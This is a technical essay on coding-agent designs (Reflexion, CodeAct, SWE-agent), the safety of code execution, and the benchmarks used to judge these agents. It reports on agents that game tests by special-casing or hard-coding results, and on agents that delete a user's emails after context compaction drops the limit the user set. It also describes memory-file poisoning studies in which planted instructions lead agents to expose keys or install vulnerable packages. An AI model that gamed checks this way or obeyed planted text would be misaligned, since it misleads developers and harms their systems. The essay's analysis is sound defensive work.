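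Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tried Reflexion without the reset, so their agent reflected after a bad step and continued in the same episode. On a set of difficult smart-home requests, five of six models scored slightly lower with Reflexion than when they answered in one go, and the sixth gained 1.5 points. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The scores compare the agent's commands with a reference answer, so they don't measure how much damage a second attempt might do.

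### What the lessons achieved in 2023

Reflexion solved 130 of 134 household tasks, which was impressive in 2023. Its evaluator used a simple rule that counted a trial as a failure if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions. The comparison agent also started over after each failure, but without lessons from earlier attempts, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

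For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests, ran its code against them, and reflected on the failures. Its final answer was then scored with the benchmarks' hidden tests. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming problems, and LeetcodeHard contains difficult contest problems. Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with GPT-4 writing a single answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone (%) | Reflexion (%) |
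|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetcodeHard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The loss on MBPP in Python comes from the agent's own tests. Of the solutions that passed them, 16.3% were wrong there, against 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong solution passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it without reflecting on the error. Shinn and colleagues preferred the opposite error, where a bad test rejects correct code, because the agent might notice that the test is wrong and leave the code alone.

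Reflexion also reports results on 50 Rust problems with parts of the system removed. Reflection without tests lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already correct and kept editing it. Tests without reflection left accuracy at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the drop makes sense because editing correct code can break it and can't make it more correct.

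Reflexion also failed on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its lessons were not helpful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of varied exploration. It also didn't help starchat-beta, a weak open model, which solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it.

The agent has to run its code to test it, before anyone has checked it. Shinn and colleagues "highly advise" isolated execution environments for such experiments. They also warn that tests are hard to write for functions that interact with outside services, as the shop's order code does.

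### Whether a model can find its own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that much of the reported benefit of self-correction came from outside information. Reflexion's experiments on HotpotQA used the correct answers to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same 100 questions. When they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, its accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers without that information, two rounds of review lowered its accuracy from 49% to 43%.

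GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after it reviewed its own answers twice without outside feedback. GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. Checking answers against a key that the model can't see hides this weakness, because the process stops before the model can change a correct answer to a wrong one.

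Huang and colleagues' criticism applies less to Reflexion's programming results, because running tests gave the agent some information from outside the model, even though the model had written the tests. In the Rust experiment, reflection made results worse when the tests were removed, which is consistent with their criticism.

These models date from 2023, and later research is less categorical. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect of self-correction depends on the task, and that gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can find its own errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), which includes models trained to reason at length, treats the choice between a first answer and its revision as one to evaluate for each model and task. Greater ability may not solve the problem. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old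 Write?* (2026), research by Li from the same year found that stronger models correct their own errors at a lower rate than weaker ones because their remaining errors are deeper.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Reflex* that the criticism in Reflexion comes from the same model that failed, so it rarely contradicts a tool result that looks normal but is wrong. They train models to recover from errors by restoring a saved copy of the environment from just before the mistake and letting the model continue from there. This may well produce agents that reflect better, but the training still depends on resetting the environment.

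Current coding agents can usually consult compilers, error messages and the project's tests, so they don't have to rely on introspection alone. How useful the lessons they carry between attempts are then depends mostly on the quality of those checks.

### When the agent can change its own evaluator

The formula $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$ assumes that the actor cannot alter $M_e$. In the shop's repository, the tests are files in the same folder as the code. The agent can edit the failing test, delete it, mark it to be skipped, or change the expected result from 1 order to 48,213, and the test runner will report success. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists things that coding agents change to get a pass, including tests, skip markers, expected outputs and the stored data that tests rely on.

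An agent can also leave the tests alone and write code tailored to pass them. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three of Anthropic's models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In half of the tasks, one test expected a wrong value, and in the other half, two tests contradicted each other. The agents could edit the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%), and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes came from code with a special case for the faulty test, and none left an edited test behind, so making the test files read-only would not have prevented any of them.

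Impossible tasks are unusual, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They are more relevant when a developer's test is wrong, because an agent can then pass it only by breaking something else. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) saw Codex and Claude Code cheat explicitly in an environment that made it easy to edit tests or hard-code answers.

The problem may be worse on larger projects. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from file parsers to operating system kernels, and compared their scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap grew with the complexity of the task. Some agents memorised the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the program.

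A passing test is therefore weak evidence that the code works if the agent could see the test, and weaker still if the agent could edit it. The developer can compare the test files with the last committed version, run the original tests on the new code, and keep a few tests where the agent can't read them.

### What today's agents carry over

Reflexion's memory was small, and the agent wrote all of it during one task. Today's coding agents keep far more text for far longer, and others can write some of it.

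Many repositories contain an instruction file, usually CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for other agents. It might describe how to run the tests or which code style the team prefers. The harness loads this file into the context at the start of every session. The file may also refer to other notes, which the agent opens when they seem relevant. Some products also save memories outside the repository, with facts and preferences from earlier sessions.

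The third form is the summary that the harness substitutes for a conversation when it becomes too long for the model's context. This is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) examines it in Codex and describes Codex's design as representative of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other popular agents.

Each of these can make a temporary error last. If the agent saves its guess about leftover rows in the orders table as a lesson, an agent that starts next month will read it as established knowledge about the project, with nothing to mark it as unchecked.

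Summaries more often do harm by leaving things out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between developers and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. The agent can reread a file to recover a lost detail of the code, but an instruction such as "don't touch the production database" may exist only in the conversation.

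In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed at first. The summary then omitted this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Agents seem to break a user's limits after summarization because the summary omits those limits, not because the context is shorter. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared agents that had the full conversation, a summary that kept the user's limits, or a summary that omitted them. The first two groups violated the limits in 0% of cases and the third in 87%. The experiment deliberately gave agents an opportunity to overstep, so 87% isn't an everyday rate. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that pinning such rules, so that compaction can't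 remove them, restores the protection. A developer whose agent can't pin rules can repeat them after each summary or put them in the instruction file.

### Hostile text that outlasts the session

Someone can influence an agent by planting text in these stores instead of in a single task. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built a workspace for an imaginary software engineer and placed harmful instructions in files that the agent loaded automatically or could consult. They then gave Claude Code and Codex ordinary tasks, with two models each and ten trials per combination.

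One planted instruction, presented as a project rule, was to add code that exposes the user's private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another was to install an outdated package with known security holes, which looked like normal setup work. Haiku complied in every trial, Opus in 90% and GPT-5.5 in 80%. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but not because it saw the danger. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it.

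An agent can also refuse an instruction but leave it in place for the next session. Gadgil and colleagues ran a second series with three sessions in a row, and Opus 4.7 again refused to expose the key every time. It described the instruction as unsafe but never removed it, so a later session with a weaker model could still obey it. The Codex models usually deleted the instruction. Leaving the file for the user to correct is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes instructions creates other problems, but it only works if the user reads the warning and acts on it.

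All four models have successors, and ten trials give only rough percentages. The experiment also starts with the text already in place, and Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make an agent overwrite its own instruction files using outside content. Other memory systems may be easier to poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises research in which one model stored false memories from outside documents in up to 99.8% of attempts. When a later session retrieved such a memory, the agent took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations.

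Hostile advice about coding style had a much less obvious effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote instruction files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. They gave 36 programming tasks to two agents, Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and OpenCode (with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance. They also made 204 comparisons between a solution written with a hostile file and one written without it. Only one of the two was secure in 30 comparisons, and in half of those 30 it was the one written without the file.

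Each agent did each task only once per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A vague preference may also be easier to ignore than a specific command to install something. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models could still write insecure code after recognising the attack. In one task, DeepSeek described the file as adversarial and decided to disregard it, but still wrote an insecure solution, although its solution without the file had been secure. In 18 sessions, the model identified the file as an attack in its reasoning, but in only four of them did it mention the file in its final message to the developer.

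Some planted text contains no suspicious commands, so filters that look for them will miss it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that a false statement of company policy can look identical to a true one when the agent saves it. The benchmark therefore checks the memory after the first task, then tests in a separate session whether the false entry affects the agent's answers. An analyst can do the same with a harmless false fact before trusting a product's memory.

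### A record of every store

Before the agent runs on the laptop, the analyst should record who can write to each store, when the agent reads it, and how to clear it.

| What carries over | Who can write it | When the agent reads it | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in the repository | Colleagues, the agent, and outsiders whose changes the shop accepts | At the start of every session | Restore a reviewed version from git on every branch in use |
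| Notes that the instruction file refers to | The same people and the agent | When they seem relevant to the task | Delete the entry and search for copies in other files |
| Memories the product saves outside the repository | The agent and any program running under the developer's account | Depends on the product, possibly in every project | Use the product's settings or delete its files, which the repository's history doesn't cover |
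| Summary of a long session | The model, from everything in its context | At every later step of the session | Start a new session and repeat the rules |
| Changes left by earlier attempts | The agent and, on shared systems, everyone else | When a command returns them | Restore source files from git; the database needs its own recovery plan |

The table includes programs that run under the developer's account because of a Cisco demonstration that Gadgil and colleagues describe. A malicious software package changed Claude Code's saved memory and settings, and the change affected every project and survived a reboot. Anthropic has since closed that particular route.

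Deleting a bad instruction doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it. In Gadgil and colleagues' repeated sessions, Haiku 4.5 added the key-exposing code in 60% of first attempts and in all later ones. They attribute the rise to the source file left from the first session, which already contained the code and made it look like an accepted part of the project. After removing a planted instruction, the developer also has to check everything the agent wrote while that instruction was in place.

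## Measuring what one action can do when actions are code (CodeAct)

Instruction files and saved memories influence which action an agent takes next, and the form of that action partly determines how much it can change. In early agents, each action named one tool, and the harness called that tool once. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which the model instead writes a Python program as its action. One program can change a single file or every file on the laptop, and a reader can't always tell which from the code.

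### One request in three formats

Wang and colleagues compared actions written as text, as JSON and as Python. JSON is a standard notation for structured data, and most tool calls use it today. In the web shop, a request to read the failing test might look like this:

```
Text:    Action: read_file, path: tests/test_orders.py
JSON:    {"action": "read_file", "path": "tests/test_orders.py"}
Python:  read_file(path="tests/test_orders.py")
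```

All three return the same file. With text or JSON, the harness looks up the tool's name in its list of tools and calls the matching function. If the name isn't in the list, nothing happens. With Python, the action is a program, here one line long, and the harness passes it to an interpreter that runs any valid program it receives.

A text or JSON action produces one call. A program $p$ that starts when the laptop is in state $s$ produces a sequence of calls,

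$$(p, s) \mapsto (k_1, k_2, \ldots, k_n),$$

and both the number of calls $n$ and their arguments can depend on $s$. An approval prompt shows $p$, but it is the calls $k_1$ to $k_n$ that change the laptop.

### What a program adds

A program can save a tool's result in a variable and pass it to another tool, so the model doesn't have to copy it from one action to the next. The program can also repeat a step for every item in a list, or take a step only if a condition holds. In CodeAct the interpreter keeps running between actions, so a variable the agent sets in its third action is still available in the twentieth.

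The program can use any Python package on the machine, and Wang and colleagues' published example prompt includes instructions for installing more. The agent can therefore expand its action space during the task by installing code written by strangers, who may be malicious.

Python also reports errors in detail, usually with the line that failed. The harness returns the report as an observation, so the model can correct the program in its next action. Developers who build JSON tools have to write much of this feedback themselves. Wang and colleagues also expected models to be good at writing actions in Python, because the models had seen so much code in training.

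Models were already writing code to control other software before CodeAct. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys many of these earlier systems. According to Wang and colleagues, most earlier work had the model write one complete program and counted the task as failed if that program didn't work. CodeAct put the programs into a loop like ReAct's, so the model could run a few lines of code and use the output to decide what to write next.

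CodeAct prompts the model to attempt fewer things at a time instead of putting too much code in one block. Short blocks limit how much can happen before the model next sees a result, but the prompt can't enforce them, because the interpreter will also run a long block.

Variables also have the disadvantage that their values don't enter the context unless the program prints them, whereas the result of an ordinary tool call does. Wang and colleagues report that their agent sometimes imagined what a variable contained without printing it. On the laptop, a program could count the orders, find 48,213 of them, and use that number in its next line without the model seeing it.

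### The experiments of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, eight of them openly available. The first experiment used API-Bank, a set of tasks that each required one correct tool call. Loops and variables don't help with a single call, so the experiment mainly measured how well each model knew the format. Code was the best format for eight of the 17 models, and for most of the 17 it did about as well as the alternatives or better. But OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview got 82.7% of its calls right in JSON and only 76.7% in code. Wang and colleagues suspected that companies had trained their commercial models on JSON specifically.

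For the second experiment they wrote 82 tasks that usually needed several calls to several tools, and named the collection M3ToolEval. The tasks covered web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. The model received no worked examples and had ten turns to find the exact answer. These are the success rates for some of the models:

| Model | Code (%) | JSON (%) | Text (%) |
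|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 74.4 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 67.1 | 56.1 | 45.1 |
| claude-2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| gemini-pro | 22.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| lemur-70b-chat-v1 (open) | 13.4 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (open) | 11.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (open) | 0.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

gpt-4-1106-preview, which had done worse with code on single calls, now solved 61 tasks with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON. Its gain therefore probably came from combining tools, not from greater familiarity with Python. It also averaged 5.5 turns with code, 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON. Part of that difference comes from the higher success rate, because a run ended once the answer was right and could otherwise continue to the tenth turn.

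Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but the weak open models gained little. CodeLlama-7b, for example, rose from 2.4% to 4.9%, which means it solved four of the 82 tasks instead of two. Wang and colleagues then trained two small open models on about 7,100 recorded runs, favouring those in which a model made an error and corrected it. The one based on Mistral reached 12.2% on the same tasks, while the one based on Llama 2 still solved none.

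All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current coding agent performs. The result that still matters is that a capable model gets more done per action when it can write programs.

### One approval and 400 edits

For the analyst, getting more done per action also means that more can go wrong per action. Suppose the web shop's move from euros to cents requires the agent to rename `price` to `price_cents` in all 400 files. With a tool that edits one file, the agent makes 400 tool calls, and a developer who approves each action makes 400 decisions. With code, the agent needs one loop and the developer makes one decision:

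```
for each file under folder:
    replace "price" with "price_cents" in file
```

If `folder` is `/home/dev/shop`, the loop edits the shop's source code, and git can restore every committed file. But variables persist between actions, so `folder` may still be `/home/dev` from a search for the settings file a dozen actions earlier. The same two lines would then go through everything the developer keeps on the laptop, including other clients' projects, exported price lists and files that git has never recorded. The approval prompt looks the same in both cases because the program's text doesn't include the value of `folder`.

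Like the price migration, the loop can stop partway. A second run would then turn `price_cents` into `price_cents_cents` in the files the first run had already changed.

Asking for 400 approvals isn't clearly safer, since people soon stop reading prompts that all look alike. A developer can review a short loop more carefully than 400 separate edits, provided the prompt contains what the loop depends on. The agent could first run a read-only program to print the folder and the matching files. The editing program should then include the full list, so that the developer approves 400 named files instead of whatever the variable holds.

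### Permitted names and actual effects

Many harnesses let the developer list tools or commands that may run without approval. Such a list limits what the agent can do only if every entry is itself limited. An entry for `python` permits anything that a Python program can do under the developer's account. The command that runs the tests is less safe than it looks, because it executes whatever code is in the test files, and the agent may have just edited them.

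A list of permitted packages has a similar weakness, because a program can do damage by calling a permitted package many times. Hugging Face publishes smolagents, a library for building agents that act by writing Python. Its local interpreter imports only the packages that the developer has listed and limits the number of operations. Even so, Hugging Face notes in *Secure code execution* that if the list includes Pillow, an image-processing package, a program could save thousands of images and fill the hard drive.

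Such lists can still prevent many accidents. To know what they leave open, the analyst has to check whether each entry can run a program that the agent wrote or changed. If it can, the entry is limited only by the permissions of the account it runs under or by a boundary outside the interpreter.

### What a check before execution can establish

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what a checker can determine about a program's safety by reading its code. Let $\varphi_p$ be the function that program $p$ computes, and let $C$ be a set of such functions. If some programs compute a function in $C$ and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program $p$, whether $\varphi_p \in C$. The changes a program makes to files can count as part of its output, so the theorem applies to properties such as "never writes outside the project folder".

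To see why, suppose a perfect checker existed for that property. For any program $q$ that writes no files, we could build a new program that runs $q$ and then writes one file outside the folder. The new program breaks the rule exactly when $q$ finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such $q$ ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

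The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong, but it allows one that lacks one of these properties. For example, a checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, though this means refusing some harmless ones. The loop above becomes easy to check if it lists the 400 paths explicitly and calls only one editing function. A harness can also accept only a small language, without general loops or file access, in which such questions are easy to answer.

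The theorem also doesn't apply to enforcement while the program runs. The operating system can block a write outside the project folder by checking the path when the program tries to write, without predicting what the program will do. However, the program may have made some of its changes before a write is blocked.

In practice, missing information is often a bigger obstacle than undecidability. If a program reads a folder name from a file, or deletes whatever rows a query returns, its effect depends on what that file or database contains when it runs. A reviewer may understand every line and still not know what the program will do on a particular laptop. Running it first on a copy helps only as far as the copy resembles the original. For example, the price migration might well have worked on a test database with ten clean orders.

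### When code is the narrower choice

An agent that writes programs is not necessarily more dangerous than one that makes tool calls. A JSON call to a shell tool contains one name and one argument, but the argument can be any command, including one that starts a Python program. An interpreter, meanwhile, may be able to affect almost nothing by itself.

OpenAI added such an interpreter to its products with GPT-5.6, which became generally available on 9 July 2026 according to Vaughan (2026), in *Programmatic Tool Calling*. The model writes JavaScript that calls tools, and OpenAI runs it on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the environment has no direct network access, general file system or package installation. A program can't start other programs, and its variables don't persist to the next one. It can affect the outside world only through the tools the developer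 has enabled.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the program can call only a function that looks up how much of a product is in stock and another that looks up how much customers want. The model could write a loop that calls them a million times, which might be slow and expensive, but no combination of the two changes any data. The comparison on the developer's laptop would be as follows:

| What the agent can use | Most that one action can do | What the harness can check before each effect |
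|---|---|---|
| JSON tool that reads one file in the project | Read that file | The path |
| JSON shell tool | Anything the developer's account can do | The command, but not what the programs it starts will do |
| Python running under the developer's account | Anything the developer's account can do | The program's text |
| Restricted JavaScript with two lookup functions | Many lookups | Each lookup and its arguments |
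| Restricted JavaScript with a shell tool enabled | Anything the developer's account can do, many times over | Each command, with the same gap as for the JSON shell tool |

The last row describes a real option, because OpenAI lets developers give these programs shell and file-editing tools. A local shell tool restores most of the access that the restricted environment removed. The analyst therefore has to judge an agent by which functions its programs can call and whose permissions those functions have, rather than by the format of its actions.

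This design also partly fixes the mismatch between one approval and many effects. When a program calls a tool that belongs to the developer's application, OpenAI's runtime pauses the program and sends the call to the application, which runs the tool and returns the result. If the loop over 400 files used an editing tool of this kind, the harness would receive 400 requests, each with a specific path, even though the developer had approved only one program. A simple rule could refuse the first request for a path outside the project. Anthropic's version, which runs Python in a container on Anthropic's servers, pauses in the same way.

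OpenAI advises developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even when it comes from a program on OpenAI's own servers, and to require approval for high-impact actions however the model requests them. Although OpenAI promotes calling tools from programs, it recommends ordinary tool calls by default for writes and other actions that need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary".

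In *Programmatic tool calling*, Anthropic describes a field that marks each tool as callable directly, from code or both. It says the field "guides" Claude towards the permitted route, which is weaker than a guarantee. Every tool request records whether it came from a program, so the application can check the route itself. Anthropic doesn't let programs call its tools for operating a computer or a browser, or tools from its connector for outside services.

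### From CodeAct to current products

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that began in 2024 as OpenDevin, based its main agent on CodeAct and let it run shell commands as well as Python. Smolagents made the approach available to developers who build their own agents. In *smolagents 1.25.0*, Hugging Face reports that agents writing code need 30% fewer steps than those writing JSON. Wang and colleagues had already reported reductions of up to 30%, so Hugging Face may well be repeating their result rather than reporting a new measurement.

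Hugging Face's warnings about the local interpreter have become blunter over time. In the older tutorial, the company describes it as more secure than ordinary Python and says it had never observed any damage, but admits that the solution is "not watertight". With version 1.25.0, Hugging Face states that a program can bypass the restrictions and that nobody should use them as a security boundary. In *Python code executors*, it repeats that the interpreter is not a sandbox and points developers to Docker containers and several cloud services.

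Moving the code elsewhere protects the laptop but not the shop's other systems. If a program in a cloud sandbox receives the production password to run the tests, it can still empty the orders table. The results also have to return to the laptop safely. Loading data saved in Python's pickle format, which is common, can run code. Smolagents therefore uses JSON by default, and Hugging Face warns developers to allow pickle only if they fully trust the environment the data comes from.

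Wang and colleagues warned in their impact statement that an agent free to run code inside a sandbox, as CodeAct allows, might in the worst case "break free of the sandbox restriction" and do harm through a cyberattack. They compared this to science-fiction films and called for better safety mechanisms. Their own agents struggled with simple multi-step tasks and posed no such threat. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on forbidden targets in the AI Security Institute's simulations make the warning harder to dismiss, although Astra broke rules it had been given rather than defeating a technical barrier.

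Companies returned to the design in 2025 mainly to save tokens. Many agents now connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024, and some have thousands of tools. Each tool's description takes up context, and so does each result. In *Code execution with MCP*, Anthropic proposes presenting the tools as code files that the agent can open as needed. In its example, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce, a customer database, and this approach reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. That reduction comes from one favourable example and isn't an average. Anthropic also acknowledges that running agent-written code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, and raises security concerns that direct tool calls avoid.

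Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) launched the feature in which a program pauses at each tool call. One example asks which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget. With ordinary calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context and the model adds them up itself. If a program makes the calls and does the sums, the model sees only the two or three names it returns.

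The measured gains vary a great deal with the task:

| Test | Tokens or cost | Success or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, complex research tasks (2025) | 37% fewer tokens | Not given for these tasks |
| Anthropic, internal knowledge retrieval (2025) | Not given | From 25.6% to 28.5% |
| Anthropic, project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer input tokens | No change |
| Anthropic, customer service with one or two calls per turn | About 8% higher cost | No change |

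All four results come from tests by Anthropic, which sells the feature, but they are more believable because the last one is unfavourable to it. Alper's *Code execution with MCP* reports an outside test with consistent results. Code used 78.5% fewer input tokens than ordinary MCP calls, although each run took 7% longer on average. Both methods succeeded every time, so the tasks were too easy to show whether code improves the results.

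None of these tests measured harm. The savings come mainly from keeping intermediate results out of the model's context, which also removes the model's chance to notice that one looks wrong. In the four turns on the developer's laptop, the number 48,213 at least appeared in the context, where a more careful model might have questioned it. A program that counted the rows, found more than one and cleared the table could report only that the test now passes. Keeping results out of the context does help privacy, since customers' names and addresses can pass from one system to another without the model seeing them. But the conversation then contains only the program and its final output, so a developer who wants to know what happened needs a log of the calls.

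The tasks that gain most from code don't need the closest supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend ordinary tool calls when the model has to think about each result before its next step, as it usually does when finding the cause of a failing test. A program is more useful for a large, predictable search, such as listing which of the shop's 400 files mention `price`. The agent can do that search with read-only functions, and the developer can check the list before allowing any edits.

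## Examining the interface between agent and computer (SWE-agent)

Searching the web shop's 400 files for `price` from an ordinary shell could print a thousand lines, all of which would enter the model's context. Changing a line with the shell's tools usually prints nothing to confirm the edit. Programmers avoid both problems by working in a code editor. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that models need something comparable, an agent-computer interface with commands and output designed around their weaknesses. Its experiments kept the model fixed and varied only the interface, so they show how much the interface contributed.

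### What the model can type and what it sees

SWE-agent adds about ten commands to the Linux shell. In each turn the model writes a thought and one command, as in ReAct.

Three of the commands search for file names, text in one file, or text in a whole folder. They return at most 50 results. If a search finds more, the harness shows none of them and suggests a narrower search, which keeps the context short but requires another turn from the agent.

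The `open` command shows 100 lines of a file at a time. Each line is numbered, and the harness also shows the file's path, its total length and the number of lines above and below the visible part. The `edit` command takes a first line, a last line and the new text. The model can copy the line numbers from the viewer instead of working them out, and the harness automatically shows it the changed part of the file after the edit.

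After an edit to a Python file, the harness runs flake8, a Python error checker, and looks for a short list of errors such as wrong indentation and undefined names. If the edit introduced one, the harness discards the edit and returns the error, the edit as it would have looked, and the original lines. When Yang and colleagues left out the preview of the failed edit, the model more often sent the same command again. The check also blocks some sensible work. To remove an argument from a function, the agent has to remove every use of it beforehand or in the same edit, because the code would otherwise refer to a name that no longer exists.

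The harness also edits the conversation. It keeps all of the model's thoughts and commands but only the last five observations, replacing each older one with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". If a command prints nothing, the harness returns a message that it ran successfully without output, because models otherwise tended to run more commands to find out what had happened. On the developer's laptop, a command that silently emptied the orders table would produce the same message, since the message confirms that the command finished but doesn't show what it changed.

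### One repair from start to finish

Yang and colleagues published the full transcript of a repair to pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint can warn about comments that begin with chosen tags, such as "TODO". A user had reported that it ignored tags made only of punctuation, such as "???".

GPT-4 Turbo needed 13 commands. It reproduced the bug by creating a small file with one comment tagged "YES" and another tagged "???", then running pylint on it and getting a warning only for the first.

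The model then searched the project for `--notes`, the option that sets the tags. SWE-agent's search command passes the term to grep, a search program, which parsed `--notes` as one of its own options. The observation contained grep's error messages and then the line "No matches found", although no search had taken place. The model wrote that it would put the term in quotes, but it sent the same command and got the same result. It then searched for `notes` and found 24 matches in 11 files, nine of them in `misc.py`.

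The agent opened that file, scrolled down and found the pattern that recognises tags. The pattern required a word boundary after the tag, a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character, and there is none between a question mark and a colon. The agent changed the pattern to accept either the end of the text or any character except a letter, digit or underscore after the tag. It ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and typed `submit`, which turns the edits into a patch.

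The patch passed the benchmark's tests. The pylint developers' fix is stricter and accepts only a colon, white space or the end of the text, so Yang and colleagues caution that the agent's version may have effects the tests don't catch.

The failed search also points to a security risk, because a special command may be a thin wrapper around an ordinary program, and text meant as data can reach that program as an option. Grep can do little harm this way, but the standard program `find` has an option to delete whatever it finds, so a careless wrapper around it could turn a search into a deletion.

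### The results of 2024

The pylint repair is one task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 reported problems from 12 Python projects. The agent receives the project and the report, and its patch counts as a solution if the benchmark's tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 286 tasks, or 12.47%. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved relevant files and asked a model for a patch in one go.

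Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the interface on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks:

| Setup with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| Without the worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| Without the search commands | 15.7 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0 |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3 |
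| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7 |
| Search showing one result at a time | 12.0 |
| Plain shell | 11.0 |
| Without the edit command | 10.3 |
| Plain shell without the worked example | 7.3 |

The full interface beat the plain shell by 7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues' introduction reports a difference of 10.7 points, but it compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no worked example. Six runs of the complete system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the larger differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.7-point difference for the worked example could be.

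Without its edit command, SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell, so easy editing seems to have been essential to the gain. The one-by-one search, modeled on search in ordinary text editors, performed worse than having no search commands. The agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

Editing remained difficult even with the full interface. The syntax check rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of runs on the 2,294 tasks. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed first try. Harder edits are more likely to fail the first time, so this drop doesn't prove that one failure causes the next. Loops of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved Lite tasks, and wrong or overly narrow solutions for 52.0%.

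### What has become of SWE-bench

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked, and announcements of new models came to report scores on it as standard. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

By then the benchmark had lost much of its value. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI called Verified "increasingly contaminated" because models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

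OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI that has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests required a class to have the exact name the original programmer had chosen.

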